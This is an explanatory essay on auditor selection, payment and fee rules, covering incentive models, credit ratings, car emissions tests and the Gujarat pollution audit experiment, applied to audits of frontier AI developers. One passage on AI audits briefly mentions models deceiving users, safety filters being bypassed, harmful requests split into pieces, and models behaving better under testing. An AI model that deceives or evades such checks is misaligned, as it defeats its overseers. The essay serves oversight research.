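# Who chooses and pays the auditor: assignment and fee rules that reduce conflicts of interest, and their use for AI developers

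## What an independent audit is, and the three decisions that shape it

An independent audit is an examination of a firm, which here can mean a company, a single plant or a public body, by an outside body against a stated standard, for other people to use. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Other audits cover factory emissions, food safety or computer security. In most of these fields the firm chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to keep the firm content. Governments and researchers have proposed or tried several ways to remove that reason: drawing the auditor by lottery, having a regulator appoint it, paying it from a common fund, fixing its fee in advance, or having a second body repeat part of the work. The same problem now applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models, since they too mostly negotiate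 their own outside examinations.

### The parties to an audit

Accountants class audits as a type of "assurance engagement". The Australian standard, reproduced in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), defines this as an engagement in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to reach a conclusion about how something measures up against set criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the thing measured. *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party, so a check that managers commission only for themselves does not qualify.

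Take a dye works whose permit caps the dust that its boiler chimney may give off. Once a year an engineer from an outside laboratory puts a probe into the chimney, compares the reading with the permit and writes a report, which goes to the environmental regulator. The dye works is the audited firm, the laboratory is the auditor and the permit limit is the standard. The users are the regulator and, at one remove, the people who live downwind. (Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat work under a scheme much like this, and it became the setting for the best-known experiment on the subject.)

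The report covers one chimney on one day, so it does not prove that the works is clean. Financial auditors face the same limit. They offer "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission's *Audit Policy* (2010), a consultation paper written after the banking crisis, describes as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Auditors test samples and look for errors large enough to matter. Readers often expect more than that, and auditors call the difference the "expectation gap".

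According to the *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, tens of millions of people depend on company audits, though most will never read one. Their pensions and savings are invested in audited companies. The study traces the financial audit to the split between owners and managers. Shareholders want managers to run the company for shareholders' benefit but can see only part of what managers do, so they need an outsider to confirm the figures. Victorian investors in British railways had this problem early on, and several of today's large audit firms date from that period. Pollution regulators have a more practical need, because a small team of inspectors can monitor many more plants if it can trust the laboratories' reports.

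### Why the audited firm usually does the hiring

An audit does not inherently require the audited firm to hire the auditor. According to ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, the responsible party (here, the audited firm), the users, or both together may engage the auditor, who has to demonstrate independence in every case. The firm ends up hiring the auditor for practical reasons.

One is the auditor's need for information that the audited firm controls. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, mostly American industries, describes this as a persistent difficulty. The laboratory cannot take measurements at the chimney unless somebody opens the gate, runs the boiler at its normal load and hands over the fuel records. A contract between the auditor and the firm is the simplest way to arrange this.

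Another decision is who pays for the audit. Where the law requires an audit, it usually places the duty on the firm, and the firm treats the fee as an ordinary business expense. Where no law applies, a firm may still buy an audit because its customers want one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body, to show that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid goods that lack it.

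The firm also knows what it needs from an auditor. A company with subsidiaries in thirty countries wants an auditor with offices in most of them and some knowledge of its industry. The Competition and Markets Authority found both among the usual selection criteria in British audit tenders.

The users of an audit are badly placed to hire the auditor themselves. Shareholders are scattered, and each has a small stake. The Competition and Markets Authority found that investors engage little directly in audit matters, and noted that they very rarely reject an appointment. People living near a dye works would find it even harder to pool their money and hire a laboratory.

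Whoever hires the auditor also agrees the scope of the work and the reporting requirements with it, according to ICAEW. If the dye works is the client, it helps decide which chimneys the laboratory visits. The European Commission's basic objection was that auditors owe their duty to shareholders and others but are paid by the company, which "creates a distortion within the system".

### Who selects, who pays and who sets the price

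Hiring an auditor involves three decisions that a regulator could separate: who selects the auditor, who pays, and who sets the fee. Ordinarily, the manager of the dye works chooses one of a few laboratories, negotiates the fee with it and pays the invoice.

If only the selection changes, the regulator keeps a list of qualified laboratories and assigns one to each plant, by lottery or some other rule, while the plant still negotiates and pays the fee. The laboratory no longer owes the job to the plant's manager, but it still depends on him for its money. Selection also includes renewal, because a laboratory that was chosen by lottery this year, but that the plant may keep next year if it likes the result, has much the same reason to please the plant as one the plant chose itself.

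In another arrangement, the manager still chooses the laboratory, but every plant contributes to a fund that pays the fees. The plants still bear the cost as a group, but no plant can withhold the fee over a report it dislikes. It can still switch laboratories the next year, so changing only the payer leaves much of the pressure in place. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to a levy for funding AI audits, including insurers, pools administered by a regulator, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any of these yet because they consider the evidence too thin.

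The size of the fee is a separate issue from who pays it. If the two sides bargain, a firm can push the fee so low that the auditor has no time to do the job, or it can pay generously and expect leniency in return. A fee set in advance by an outsider prevents both, even if the firm still chooses and pays the auditor. How much price matters depends on the market. The Competition and Markets Authority examined 229 audit tenders with at least two bidders at large British listed companies and found that the cheapest bid lost in 57% of them. In 131 changes of auditor, the new auditor's first-year fee was lower than its predecessor's last fee in 44% of cases and higher in 46%. Large companies, then, do not seem to choose auditors mainly on price. This is weak evidence about small factories, which may treat a pollution report as a formality to obtain as cheaply as possible.

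Writers often treat these decisions as one. Stein and colleagues put outside auditors that an AI developer "selected or paid" in one category and publicly appointed auditors in another, which leaves no obvious place for an auditor whom a regulator appoints and the developer pays. The European Commission suggested that a third party, perhaps a regulator, could take over the auditor's appointment, pay and length of engagement together. Even if this had worked, it would have been unclear which change had helped, or whether a cheaper one would have been enough. In 2010 the Commission knew of no test of such a model outside German cooperatives and savings banks.

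### Safeguards that leave the choice with the client

Most audit law takes a milder approach. It lets the audited firm keep choosing its auditor and relies mainly on four measures meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest.

- Rotation makes an auditor, or the partner in charge, leave a client after a set number of years.
- Limits on consulting stop an auditor from selling a client other services that may be worth more than the audit.
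- Audit committees, panels of directors who do not manage the company, take over the choice and supervision of the auditor from the executives.
- Disclosure rules oblige auditors to reveal financial ties, for example when one client supplies a large share of their income.

Each of these rules addresses a real problem, but none changes who picks the auditor. A 2006 survey cited by the European Commission found that more than half of the responding companies had kept the same auditor for over seven years, and 31% for over fifteen. The usual objection to rotation is that a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch. The standard example of the consulting problem is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after misreporting its profits. One commentator quoted by the Competition and Markets Authority wrote that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising Enron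 than from checking its books. The accountants' international code of ethics at the time set the disclosure threshold at 15% of a firm's total fees from one public-interest client.

Audit committees come closest to doing so, and there is some direct evidence on how they choose. The Competition and Markets Authority asked 35 large listed companies for the internal papers from their latest audit tender, and 24 replied. Of those, 23 listed "fit", "cultural fit" or "chemistry" among their selection criteria. Only nine listed scepticism or a willingness to challenge management. In one tender, the winning bidder scored low on "challenge and tension" but made up nearly all the lost points with a high mark for "culture and style", awarded partly for good humour.

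KPMG, one of the four dominant audit firms, objected that 24 companies is a small sample, and others said that an auditor has to work with the client's staff. Both points are fair. "Cultural fit" can include a willingness to disagree politely, and one tender listed courage and integrity under that heading. But the tender papers as a whole did not support this more favourable reading, and the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that audit committees are "only a partial solution" to the problem that companies choose their own auditors.

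It stopped short of taking the choice away from them. Large investors, whom independent appointment was supposed to protect, overwhelmingly opposed it, and a blanket rule would have conflicted with EU law at the time. The authority recommended closer supervision of audit committees and a review of independent appointment after five years. The European Parliament had taken a similar position in its reply to the Commission. According to Parltrack's *Audit policy*, Parliament saw an "inevitable conflict" in companies appointing and paying their auditors, but found no case at that stage for having a third party appoint them, and asked for stronger audit committees.

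### What an audit of an AI developer examines

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They define an audit of such a company as checking whether its claims about safety and security are true, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to unpublished information. Several of them work for organizations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers have some interest in a broad definition of an audit, but their reasons for the breadth are specific enough to judge separately.

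The subject matter falls roughly into four parts. The first is how models behave, including whether they will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether they deceive users, and whether the filters around them can be bypassed. The second is security, above all whether an intruder could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the company's safeguards. The third is internal use, because staff may work with models that the public never sees and give them wider permissions than the public product has. The fourth is how the company makes safety decisions, including who can approve or stop a release, what the records show about past approvals, and whether safety staff are pressured to sign off early. Records of computing use help with several of these, since they can reveal a large, unannounced training run.

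Testing a model covers the first part and little else. A tester gives a model tasks under set conditions and records what it does. The results may be accurate and still mislead about the company's systems as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The tester may see the company's best-behaved model while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test, which changes how the same model behaves. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out in pieces when other software combines its answers. A company can also guard its public service well while leaving the computers that store its weights exposed. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

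The dye works is also easier to audit because its permit sets a numerical limit. For AI developers, the standard is a mixture of new laws, industry practice and the company's own safety policy, and Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. The auditor therefore has to use a lot of judgement, which is harder for an outsider to check afterwards than a dust reading.

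Auditing an AI developer also takes longer than testing a chimney's emissions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a review of one system, typically over a few weeks, with limited internal information. The second takes months and adds interviews with staff and a broader review of company practice. The third is an engagement of several years with full access to the models, and the fourth is continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026 they judged the first level achievable, the second close to achievable, and the upper two not yet feasible. Any competent laboratory can take over a chimney test at a week's notice, but an auditor two years into a third-level engagement would be far harder to replace, regardless of who chose it.

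## How being hired and paid by the audited firm biases the auditor

An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and one that hides it risks being caught. Economists mostly treat an auditor's honesty as the result of weighing these two risks. Writing the comparison in symbols also shows what a lottery, a common fund, a fixed fee or a repeat check would change.

### When an honest report costs more than a false one

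Suppose the laboratory at the dye works finds more dust than the permit allows. It can report the reading or write down a lower one. An honest report may lead the manager to refuse the bill, or to hire someone else next year. A false report carries a chance, p, that somebody finds out. The laboratory then suffers a loss, L, which covers fines, a suspended licence and any other clients who leave. A laboratory that cares only about money reports honestly when

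D ≤ p × L

where D is what it expects to lose by displeasing the client. That loss has two parts:

D = (w × F) + (d × Q)

F is this year's fee, and w is the chance that the manager withholds it over a bad report. Q is the value of keeping the client for later years, and d is how much a bad report raises the chance that the client leaves. (Real auditors also have consciences, so the model is a harsh one.)

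Q is smaller than the sum of future fees, because a laboratory that loses a client also stops spending money on it. The real loss each year is the fee minus the costs that the laboratory would save, which economists call a quasi-rent. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained where quasi-rents come from. A new auditor has to learn the business, and the client has the bother of changing over, so the existing auditor can charge somewhat more than its own costs before a rival undercuts it. If the quasi-rent is a per year, the discount rate is i, and a contented client stays from one year to the next with probability s, then keeping the client for next year is worth

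Q = a/(1+i) + a·s/(1+i)² + a·s²/(1+i)³ + … = a / (1 + i − s)

In an invented example, the laboratory charges $1,000 for a visit that costs it $800 in wages, travel and analysis, so a is $200. With a discount rate of 10% and a 90% chance of keeping a contented client each year, Q is 200 / 0.20, or $1,000, so the client is worth a whole year's fee. If w is 10% and d is 70%, an honest report costs the laboratory $100 + $700 = $800. If outsiders detect 2% of false reports, and a fine and suspension would cost $30,000, then p × L is only $600, so the laboratory does better by lying.

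Here is what happens to the example if a regulator introduces one remedy at a time and nothing else changes.

| Remedy | Term that changes | D | p × L | Cheaper for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $800 | $600 | false report |
| A common fund pays, the plant still chooses | w falls to 0 | $700 | $600 | false report |
| A lottery every year, the plant still pays | d falls to 0 | $100 | $600 | honest report |
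| Fee fixed at $900 | a falls to $100 | $440 | $600 | honest report |
| Fee fixed at $1,200 | a rises to $400 | $1,520 | $600 | false report |
| Repeat checks catch 5% of false reports | p rises to 5% | $800 | $1,500 | honest report |

A fixed fee prevents bargaining that can leave an audit underfunded. In Gujarat, audit prices fell below the cost of the measurements. But a high fixed fee also makes each client more valuable to the laboratory, so the laboratory may be more tempted to please the plant if the plant can still switch to another. The lottery works in this example only because the plant has no say over which laboratory comes next year.

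Auditors can estimate Q too, and they compete for it. Suppose the first visit to a new plant costs $1,500, because the engineer has to learn the site. A laboratory confident of being kept on could charge as little as $500, lose $1,000 in the first year and earn it back later. Accountants call this low-balling. Regulators worried that an auditor with losses to recover would be reluctant to upset the client. DeAngelo replied that the first-year loss is gone whatever the auditor reports. The pressure comes from the later quasi-rents, which would still exist if the law banned low opening bids. This reply holds within the model, because D does not include money already spent, but real auditors may find a past loss harder to ignore.

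The size of quasi-rents in practice is uncertain. In the Competition and Markets Authority's data on large British companies, a new auditor's fee was about as likely to be above its predecessor's as below it, so low-balling is far from universal there. Unusually high fees are also ambiguous evidence of quasi-rents. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites research in which such fees persisted after the client changed auditors, which suggests that some clients cost more to audit.

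### Auditor shopping and credit ratings before 2008

Auditor shopping means choosing, or threatening to switch to, the auditor likely to give the most favourable report. The threat can work even if the client never states it. In the model, auditor shopping raises d because a client that can switch to a lenient auditor has less reason to keep a strict one.

Credit ratings became the standard example of this bias. A rating agency grades the risk that a bond's issuer will fail to repay it, and the issuer usually pays for the grade. According to Lee and Schantl (2017), issuers can see a rating privately before deciding whether to buy it. In the years before 2008, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could approach several agencies and publish only the ratings it liked.

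Shopping can distort the published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a bad security a good grade 10% of the time. If the issuer consults two agencies that make independent mistakes and shows investors only the better grade, its chance of showing a good one rises to 19%. With three agencies, it is 27%.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a fuller model, in which agencies can knowingly understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a grade earns a fee now but risks its reputation later, much the same trade-off as the laboratory faces. The 2009 working paper shows that, for the same rating policy, two competing agencies produce less total benefit than a monopoly and leave investors worse off, because issuers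 can shop between them.

Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting or when the agencies expect little damage to their reputations. They connected this to booms, when trusting investors may make up more of the market. Agencies would then have the least incentive to be honest when they rate the most securities. As a remedy, they proposed charging the fee before the agency proposes a rating and requiring every rating to be published. Other reformers wanted a regulator to assign the agency.

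The collapse of top-rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008 fits this theory, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from ratings shopping. The agencies had also underestimated how risky a pool of mortgages from different regions could be. An analyst with no commercial motive who used the same assumptions might have given many of the same grades.

### Bias without a decision to lie

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that most auditors in this position do not deliberately lie, unlike the auditor discussed so far. Their article opens with Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain whose accounts overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, failed to detect this, and a federal jury found them liable to investors for fraud. Bazerman and colleagues then cited psychological experiments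 in which people who were supposed to judge impartially unintentionally favoured the answer that suited them. They concluded that even honest auditors cannot be impartial when managers hire and pay them.

According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore later gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the audited company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the audited company's figures complied with American accounting rules. The client was imaginary, so the auditors had no future income to protect, and picturing themselves on one side was apparently enough to shift their judgement. However, the cases were designed to be ambiguous, and the result may not extend to a measurement that is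 plainly above a limit.

Doubling the penalty L should deter an auditor who is weighing up whether to lie, but it may do little to deter one who sincerely believes that the accounts are fine. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to eliminate the conflict of interest itself instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. According to a summary of their later work with Moore on the Management And Accounting Web, they also believe that auditors who disclose a conflict may become more biased, and that investors can't correct for the bias accurately. Stricter standards may not help much either, because very little ambiguity is needed to produce a biased judgement.

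The claim about penalties is too strong as a general rule. A mechanic who tests a clean car in place of a dirty one knows he is cheating, and a credible threat to his licence ought to matter to him. Even a sincere auditor may keep better records and question a convenient first impression if a second auditor is likely to repeat the work. Unconscious bias is a better explanation where the auditor has to judge something uncertain, such as whether old stock will ever sell or whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Much of auditing an AI developer involves such judgments, so heavier fines alone look like a poor solution there.

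### Reputation and the collapse of Arthur Andersen

Economists who defend client-hired auditing think these same quasi-rents can also keep an auditor honest. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that an auditor that bends its findings to please one client risks losing its others if they find out. Suppose no regulator exists and L consists entirely of lost clients. A laboratory with 50 other clients worth $1,000 each, which would lose 60% of them in a scandal, stands to lose $30,000. A laboratory with five such clients stands to lose only $3,000 and has just as much to gain from pleasing the dye works. On this view, large auditors should be more honest than small ones.

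Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, developed this into a theory of regulation. He thought auditors' main private incentive for good work was having their income spread over many clients, and he wanted rules that help market forces operate. Under a lottery, clients cannot choose their auditor, so an auditor's reputation no longer affects whether it gains or loses them. A regulator that takes away the client's choice therefore has to create a new penalty for poor work, such as removal from the list of eligible auditors.

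Some evidence supports the defenders. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office, whereas dependence on fees alone would make auditors most lenient with those clients. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that material misstatements in the accounts of American public companies have been relatively rare since 2007, compared with a common benchmark of 5%. They also interviewed 20 members of audit committees, and 19 rated audit quality in the market as strong. However, these committees choose the auditors, so their members aren't neutral. The misstatement rate counts only errors that companies later corrected, so it misses any that nobody found. A public body was also inspecting American auditors during this period, so the low rate can't be attributed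 to reputation alone.

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had thousands of other clients to lose, which by DeAngelo's reasoning should have made it one of the safest auditors. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of more than $9 billion in 2001. Enron, which collapsed late that year, had paid it about $52 million in 2000, equal to a little over half of 1% of that revenue. In 2002, after Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice, clients left in large numbers, and it stopped auditing public companies.

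The loss was as severe as the theory requires, yet the prospect of it did not deter the auditors. One likely reason is that the theory treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. The partners who ran the Enron account had much of their own standing and income tied to it, while most of the harm from a scandal would fall on colleagues in other offices. They may also have thought exposure unlikely or, as Bazerman and colleagues would suggest, have convinced themselves that the accounts were sound. None of these explanations depends on how many clients the whole firm had.

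The case is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest. Scandals that auditors prevented by standing firm leave no record, so one famous failure doesn't show how often reputation works. The case also doesn't clearly show that markets punish bad auditors, because the criminal charge alone gave clients a strong reason to leave. The collapse reduced the number of dominant audit firms to four. Governments now have a reason to avoid destroying another, which may make that threat less credible to the remaining firms.

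### Evidence on who chooses and who pays

Laboratory experiments can measure whether an auditor's report departs from what the auditor knows, which field studies rarely can. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (2004), Mayhew and Pike created experimental markets and varied who had the power to hire and fire the auditor. Moving that power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of independence violations. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations also raised total economic gains in the market.

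The auditors in that experiment still had someone to please, but that person now wanted accurate information. This supports letting a user of the audit choose the auditor. It gives less support to shareholder votes as they now work, since shareholders seldom reject the auditor that a company proposes.

Car emissions tests in New York State provide evidence on shopping around for an inspector. The tests are compulsory, and car owners can choose any licensed private garage. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the neighbourhood and the cars' make, age and mileage.

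One extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so Bennett and colleagues estimated that this meant about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival to open nearby had roughly three times the average effect.

Pass rates might be higher in a busy area because its cars are better maintained or its mechanics more skilled, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. They found that pass rates didn't rise with nearby competition at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. They also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this leaves traces in the car's computer. The test tolerates two such traces in cars up to model year 2000 and only one in newer cars. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for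 the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Together, these results are hard to explain without cheating. Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established stations did, perhaps because they had few regular customers and couldn't offer a discount.

Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, which is about as direct a measure of d as there is. The test fee was a small part of what the station stood to lose. Repairs and servicing on a typical Jeep Grand Cherokee came to more than $2,200 a year, about half of it gross margin. The state fixed the test fee, but this did not remove the incentive to pass cars to keep their owners' repair business, and stations just inside and just outside the zone with the higher fee showed no clear difference in how they responded to competition. The risk of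 punishment was also low. State inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, but the state suspended or revoked the licences of only 175 stations, fewer than one in fifty.

Similar behaviour appears when the rules change. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which is hard to attribute to repairs. Competition is also linked to leniency outside vehicle testing. Short and Toffel's review of research on outside monitors, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, lists more competition among the conditions that make monitors lenient, along with long relationships and the chance to sell the client other services.

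The New York data concern the choice of auditor. The best source on the effect of payment is *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which uses the records of a large company that inspects factories for Western brands. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Each audit checked the factory against a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety. The brand that bought the goods paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

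Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or agent paid, a drop from 6.5 to 5.9 per audit. For comparison, the count fell by 4% when the auditor had visited the factory before. The 8% figure comes from comparing audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain it. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so payment is easier to separate from control over the audit here than in most field data. Paying was associated with a modestly milder report even though the factory or agent had little control over the audit.

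The study was not a randomised experiment, so brands might have chosen to make factories pay for audits where conditions were already improving. However, people in the industry told the researchers that brands did not base this decision on a factory's violations or its rate of improvement. The study also counts only the violations that auditors recorded, and nobody returned to the factories to check the reports. The difference of 0.6 violations could therefore be problems that auditors overlooked when the factory paid, or minor faults that they added when the brand paid.

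## The Gujarat experiment: assignment, payment and checking changed together

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how auditors of industrial plants got their work and their pay. The economists ran the trial with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and used a lottery to decide which plants entered the new scheme. Because it is hard to tell how accurate an auditor's report is unless somebody repeats the measurement, engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same chimneys and drains.

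### A market that sold audits below cost

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the audit scheme began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for failing to stop the dumping of factory waste and sewage into an irrigation canal. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from an outside body, in addition to the state pollution board's own inspections. The board regulated about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

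An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board by the following February. The most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or a similar institution as their auditor. The trial covered the next most polluting tier, which used private audit firms.

Gujarat's safeguards were strict on paper and already included two of the usual remedies, rotation and the threat of a lost licence, but the plant still chose and paid its auditor. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants.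 A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Among plants that admitted paying anything, the average was about 24,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report for 3ie, that a thorough audit cost the auditor 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. The cost was at the top of that range for textile plants, which made up most of the plants studied. At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

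Several of the auditors the board considered most reputable said they had cut back or closed their audit business and turned to consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but the premium was evidently too small to keep good auditors in the market.

Nobody involved thought the system worked. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing in part that the board never followed them up, but it lost the case.

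### The four changes

The researchers started with the board's list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential. They picked 633 in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that seemed to be subject to the audit rule, and randomly placed half in the new scheme. After collecting more detail on what each plant made, they dropped 160 that turned out to be exempt. That left 473 plants, 233 in the new scheme and 240 in the old one.

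Dropping plants after a lottery can unbalance the groups, but the researchers applied the same criteria to both, and the groups remained similar in size, fuel and past penalties. However, fewer plants in the new scheme had a bag filter, which removes dust from chimney gas.

The new scheme ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The first change was in who chose the auditor. At the start of each year, the researchers invited every certified private audit firm to take part, and more firms volunteered than were needed. The researchers assigned plants to the volunteers at random, giving more plants to firms with more certified teams. Each plant had to accept the auditor it was assigned.

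The second change was that a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant. The researchers had calculated this fee from the board's own sampling charges plus a small margin. It was nearly twice the average market price, but the increase of about 21,000 rupees did not cover the expense of starting to take measurements. An auditor that had been skipping them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant on travel and laboratory work. It could earn far more by accepting the new fee and continuing to invent the numbers.

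The third change made that riskier. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at audited plants, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these repeat visits, called backchecks, might happen but not where or when. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for work, because they audited only the more polluting tier of plants. In the first year, the scheme set no penalty for a poor backcheck result, though auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme.

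In the second year, the researchers added accuracy pay. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. This put dust, acidity and other pollutants on one scale. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then took the mean of the two. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee therefore stayed the same:

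(0.25 × 35,000) + (0.25 × 40,000) + (0.5 × 52,500) = 45,000

In the 3ie report, Duflo and colleagues describe the three groups as thirds, which would make the mean 42,500. This looks like a slip, since the same passage gives the mean as 45,000.

The package therefore reduced what an auditor could lose by displeasing the plant and increased the auditor's risk of being caught filing a false report.

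### What auditors reported and what the engineers found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants in the old scheme. They did not warn the auditors, and the results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the board's decisions. The visits let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' accuracy under the two schemes.

The legal limit for airborne dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and they placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

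The engineers' readings did not bunch in the same place. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, so neither of these innocent explanations accounts for the bunching.

The engineers also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no obvious reason to make a clean client look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a very low reading. Some of the false reports therefore probably came from auditors who took no readings at all, and low audit prices may explain those reports just as well as a wish to please the client does.

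Across all the pollutants the researchers compared, about 56% of the engineers' readings at plants in the old scheme met the legal standard. In auditors' reports on the same plants, the share was about 29 percentage points higher. The table compares the two schemes, and the last two figures in its right-hand column come from the researchers' estimates of the new scheme's effect.

| Measure | Old scheme | New scheme |
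|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still recorded far more dust readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

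The 29-point gap may overstate how often auditors lied. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly or burn less fuel on the day. An honest auditor would then record a low reading, and an engineer who arrived unannounced a week later would record a high one. But cleaning up for the day doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why plants could buy audits for less than the cost of the laboratory work.

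Better auditors might also have volunteered for the new scheme. But 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit when it worked under the new scheme. The gap between the firm's readings and the engineers' readings also appeared smaller under the new scheme, but this result was less certain (p = 0.12).

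The Gujarat results look more like ordinary cost-cutting and deliberate misreporting than the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues described, though they are compatible with it. Auditors have little room to deceive themselves about a dust reading, and these auditors could evidently produce accurate numbers when the terms of the job changed.

The new scheme did little to get more plants to file audit reports. In 2009, 70% of plants in the new scheme filed a report, compared with 74% in the old one. In 2010, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that did not file claimed to be exempt, and others had closed. The board left many of the non-filers unpunished.

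### The effect on pollution

The researchers surveyed 408 plants between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audit visit. They left out plants in a parallel trial of extra government inspections to isolate the effect of the new audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one.

The practical size of this effect depends on the pollutant. For biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down waste in water, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants whose waste water was not treated further elsewhere averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average plant far above it.

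Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by an estimated 0.05, which could easily be chance. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in emissions of air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That wording makes the air result sound firmer than it is in the journal article.

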